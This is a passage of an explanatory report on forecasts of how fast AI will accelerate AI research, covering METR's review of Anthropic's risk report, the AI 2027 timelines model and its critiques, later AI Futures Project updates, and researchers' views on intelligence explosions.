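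The first threshold measures how much AI helps individuals, and the second partly measures the pace of progress. A company could therefore pass "High" long before its models improve twice as fast. It could also argue for a long time about whether it had passed, because help to individuals is hard to measure. The pace is easier to check, but once a fivefold acceleration has lasted for months, the company will already have made progress that would have taken years at the old rate.

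METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is intended to give notice before the danger is serious. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, saying that on her reading of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

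On the day METR published its findings, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to that policy.

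## How do forecasts depend on a rising rate of progress?

Suppose AI now improves twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimates for Anthropic. If the pace stays there, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles every year, they will bring almost nine years' worth, and if it doubles every six months, almost 22. The three forecasts start from the same estimate and differ only in how they assume the pace will change.

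### AI 2027's timelines model

The best-known forecast in which the rate of progress rises is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a company has a "superhuman coder" in early 2027 and superintelligence within the year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses a simulation to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. Under its definition, a company has a superhuman coder if it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

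The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon at 80% success. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The simulation calculates when the trend reaches that horizon and adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.

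This model includes a rising rate of progress in two ways. First, Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that the horizon would grow superexponentially even if AI did nothing to help research. In the simulations with superexponential growth, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Second, AI speeds up research in every simulation. The model measures progress in months at the 2024 pace, and as AI improves, each calendar month brings more months' worth of progress. The horizon therefore grows superexponentially in calendar time even in the version labelled "exponential".

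Lifland and Jurkovic's code originally miscalculated how much AI speeds up algorithmic research. For a speed-up that rises from 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives, they intended a halfway value of 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. They later estimated that the error had shifted the model's median date by about nine months.

### What shorter doublings do to a date

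If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, then *n* doublings take

$$t = T_0\,\frac{1 - 0.9^{\,n}}{0.1}$$

If a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, that horizon must double seven times to reach one work-year, which is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long. The table shows how long this and other targets would take to reach if the first doubling takes four months.

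| Target | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 work-months (250 hours) | 4.0 | 16 months | 14 months |
| 1 work-year | 7.0 | 28 months | 21 months |
| 10 work-years | 10.3 | 41 months | 26 months |
| 1,000 work-years | 16.9 | 68 months | 33 months |
| No limit | Infinitely many | Never | 40 months |

Assuming the model had its 16-hour horizon in April 2026, a successor would reach a horizon of one work-year in August 2028 if the doubling time stays constant and in January 2028 if it shrinks. This seven-month difference is small given how uncertain the other numbers are, but it becomes very large for longer targets.

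The choice of target also matters less if each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland's target of ten years is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. In this example, the longer target adds 25 months to the forecast if doubling times are constant, but only about half that if they shrink. This may seem like an advantage to someone unsure what horizon a superhuman coder needs, but it also means that the forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve.

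### Must the horizon become infinite?

The main argument that doubling times will shrink is that a system able to do tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, which constant doubling times would never reach. If such a system will ever exist, doubling times have to get shorter at some point. A second argument is that someone who can manage a one-month project may need to learn little to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two might require more new skills. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from one month to two is almost 40% quicker than going from one day to two.

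The first argument has a weakness that the forecasters acknowledged. METR measures how often a model succeeds, and people also succeed less often on longer tasks. An AI could beat every human at every task length and still have a finite horizon, because its success rate would fall below 80% at some length. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, that doesn't show that each doubling already takes less time than the last, or that it takes 10% less.

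In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The formula above approaches ten times the first doubling time as *n* grows. AI 2027 uses a first doubling time of 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. The critique reports that a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. If every doubling had taken 4.5 months, this change would have delayed arrival by more than 13 years.

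titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of only a few months at that date. The original model treated the 10% reduction as certain, although it is one of the numbers that affect the result most.

When run backwards, the model also implied that research in 2022 had moved at about 0.6 times its 2024 speed. That would mean AI had already sped research up by well over 50%, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was between 3% and 30%.

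Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that a graph they had shared did not represent a typical run of the model. They defended using judgement where data were missing, and thought titotal's alternative curve was less plausible than theirs. They said that anyone confident that doubling times don't shrink by themselves should think superhuman coders are significantly less likely to arrive by the end of 2027, but should still give this more than a 10% chance.

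The reply is a reasonable defence of making a forecast at all, since every method requires judgement. But the critique showed that the simulation added little evidence to that judgement. The forecasters' own conclusions also differed from the model's. After considering factors outside the model, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, Jurkovic gave 2028, and a group of professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave 2033.

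### A new model with more milestones

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with the *AI Futures Model*, which separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. The model tracks five milestones.

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
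| Superhuman AI Researcher | Has the research taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Leads the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

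With Lifland's median settings, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doubling times shrank and September 2028 if they did not. The new model put it in December 2031, almost five years after the earlier of those dates. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before it could fully automate coding. Adding experimental compute to the model, expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and revising other estimates each added about a year. The revised estimates partly reflect new evidence, because the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted. But the forecasters said better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

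With Kokotajlo's settings, the median forecast for the Automated Coder was 2029 if doubling times shrank (superexponential growth) and 2034 if they stayed constant (exponential growth). If he also assumed that the faster pace since 2024, about four months per doubling, would continue, the constant case gave 2030. The choice of which pace to take from METR's chart therefore changed the forecast by almost as much as the choice between exponential and superexponential growth.

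The new model also made an explosion after full automation less certain. In its median case, if only AI's research taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last, so growth slows. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Lifland put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. He raised the second figure from the model's 43%, partly because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

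### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts moved earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Based on measurement, both now thought METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A good model can therefore shorten a forecast in two ways, by raising the estimated rate of progress and by lowering the horizon the forecaster thinks is needed.

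By August the forecasters had found a method they preferred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They subtracted 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help, and assumed that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for the remainder, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The wait is then

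$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. This avoids asking what it means for a horizon to become infinite, but it relies partly on people's own reports of their uplift. Answers from Anthropic's staff had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After adjusting for an unusually strong model, Lifland and colleagues calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from them. Using that figure instead of five months would bring the date forward to November 2027.

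They also extrapolated company revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all his methods gave similar dates. That agreement is less reassuring because the same person chose the inputs for every method. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

They had also been comparing AI 2027 with events. In April they judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at roughly 70% to 90%. If the pace held steady at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario correctly predicted that coding would become heavily automated in early 2026. It also put Chinese AI about six months behind the American leader, roughly consistent with the Epoch index's estimate of about four months. It was less accurate about mid-2026,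 because China had not combined its AI companies into one national project. The largest error they listed was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, which had not increased in the survey they chose.

A single percentage for the pace doesn't show these differences, and it depends on which predictions the graders include and how they combine them. Lifland and colleagues also graded their own scenario, but they published the misses and the method, which makes their judgement easier to check than most.

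### After METR's assessment

METR's findings about Anthropic led forecasters to move their dates even earlier. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They calculated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029.

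In the model, a larger speed-up today also means faster growth in future speed-ups, so a higher starting value brings every later milestone forward. This partly explains the size of the revision. But the starting value is uncertain, because METR's range for the speed-up from AI goes as low as 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but did not expect any to change the main conclusions.

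In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That result depends on the acceleration continuing to compound, but METR measured a change in pace and could not establish how the pace would change next. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. The magazine notes that predictions of catastrophe by May remain outliers even among the people who worry most about AI.

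Some people who had long expected rapid progress were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He worries that some forecasters now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also thinks many of them should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since METR largely confirmed what the companies had been saying.

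### Forecasts with more room for a slower path

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who ran Forethought's simulation of the software loop, forecast the size of the surge instead of its date. In 2025 they estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress, the scale of the most dramatic scenarios. They based these estimates mainly on past efficiency gains, whereas the AI Futures Project focuses on research taste. Both approaches leave a substantial chance that the loop soon fades.

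AI researchers disagree about whether AI that improves itself will make progress accelerate sharply. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 25 agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

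The interviewees differed more about the route. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of steady improvements from coding assistants to automated researchers. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. In sixteen interviews, people gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute, which came up in eleven. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to try, which they often expected to be harder. One student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the rare ideas that matter.

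Company researchers attributed the split partly to experience, since they had watched one supposed limit after another disappear. Interviewees also pointed out that believers in rapid progress tend to join these companies, which have to impress investors, while academics are rewarded for scepticism. These are reasons to discount someone's view, but they don't show whether it is wrong. Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random and make no claim about what researchers in general believe. They finished the interviews in September 2025, before Anthropic's acceleration began, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

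Narayanan and Kapoor make the most gradual forecast, expecting AI to transform the economy and society over decades because people and institutions take time to adopt a technology even when its capabilities improve quickly. METR's result does little to test this, since a company's models can improve twice as fast while hospitals and schools change no faster than before. The two forecasts would conflict if much more capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption, for example by running new businesses that compete with those slow to adopt it.

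### What the forecasts got wrong

Several forecasters underestimated AI progress. METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, said that AI might match people on challenging research projects lasting months "in under a decade" if trends held. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues were citing tentative extrapolations that put the automation of such projects in AI research at mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly better than its author had expected, and that Opus 4.6 then surprised him again.

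If METR's central estimate is right, forecasts of how much AI would speed up research have also been too low. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is still consistent with the low end of METR's range. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the speed of AI companies' research would not roughly double until models had a time horizon of about six months, which they would reach in early 2028 if horizons kept growing at their recent pace. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was already close to a doubling.

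Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Anthropic predicted what it called powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this a chance of about 6%. The date has not quite passed, but METR found in November that AI was still mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers. AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the measures its authors checked in August.

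The scenario's forecast for the time horizon can be tested directly. Claude Opus 4.6 came out almost a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had an 80% horizon of about one hour, which is two doublings from 15 minutes. Before any speed-up from AI, the scenario's settings give nearly 90 minutes if every doubling takes the same time, and about 100 minutes if each takes less time than the last. Both are too high, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. The two curves also differ so little after a year that this result can hardly be used to choose between them.

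AI 2027 therefore seems to have overestimated growth in the 80% time horizon and, if METR's central estimate is right, underestimated how much AI would help researchers by late 2026. One explanation is that AI became useful to researchers before it could reliably finish long tasks alone, because people caught its mistakes. If so, a forecaster who waits for a particular time horizon could miss the start of an acceleration. But it would also be risky to extrapolate the early speed-up, since people may not be able to supervise many times as much work.
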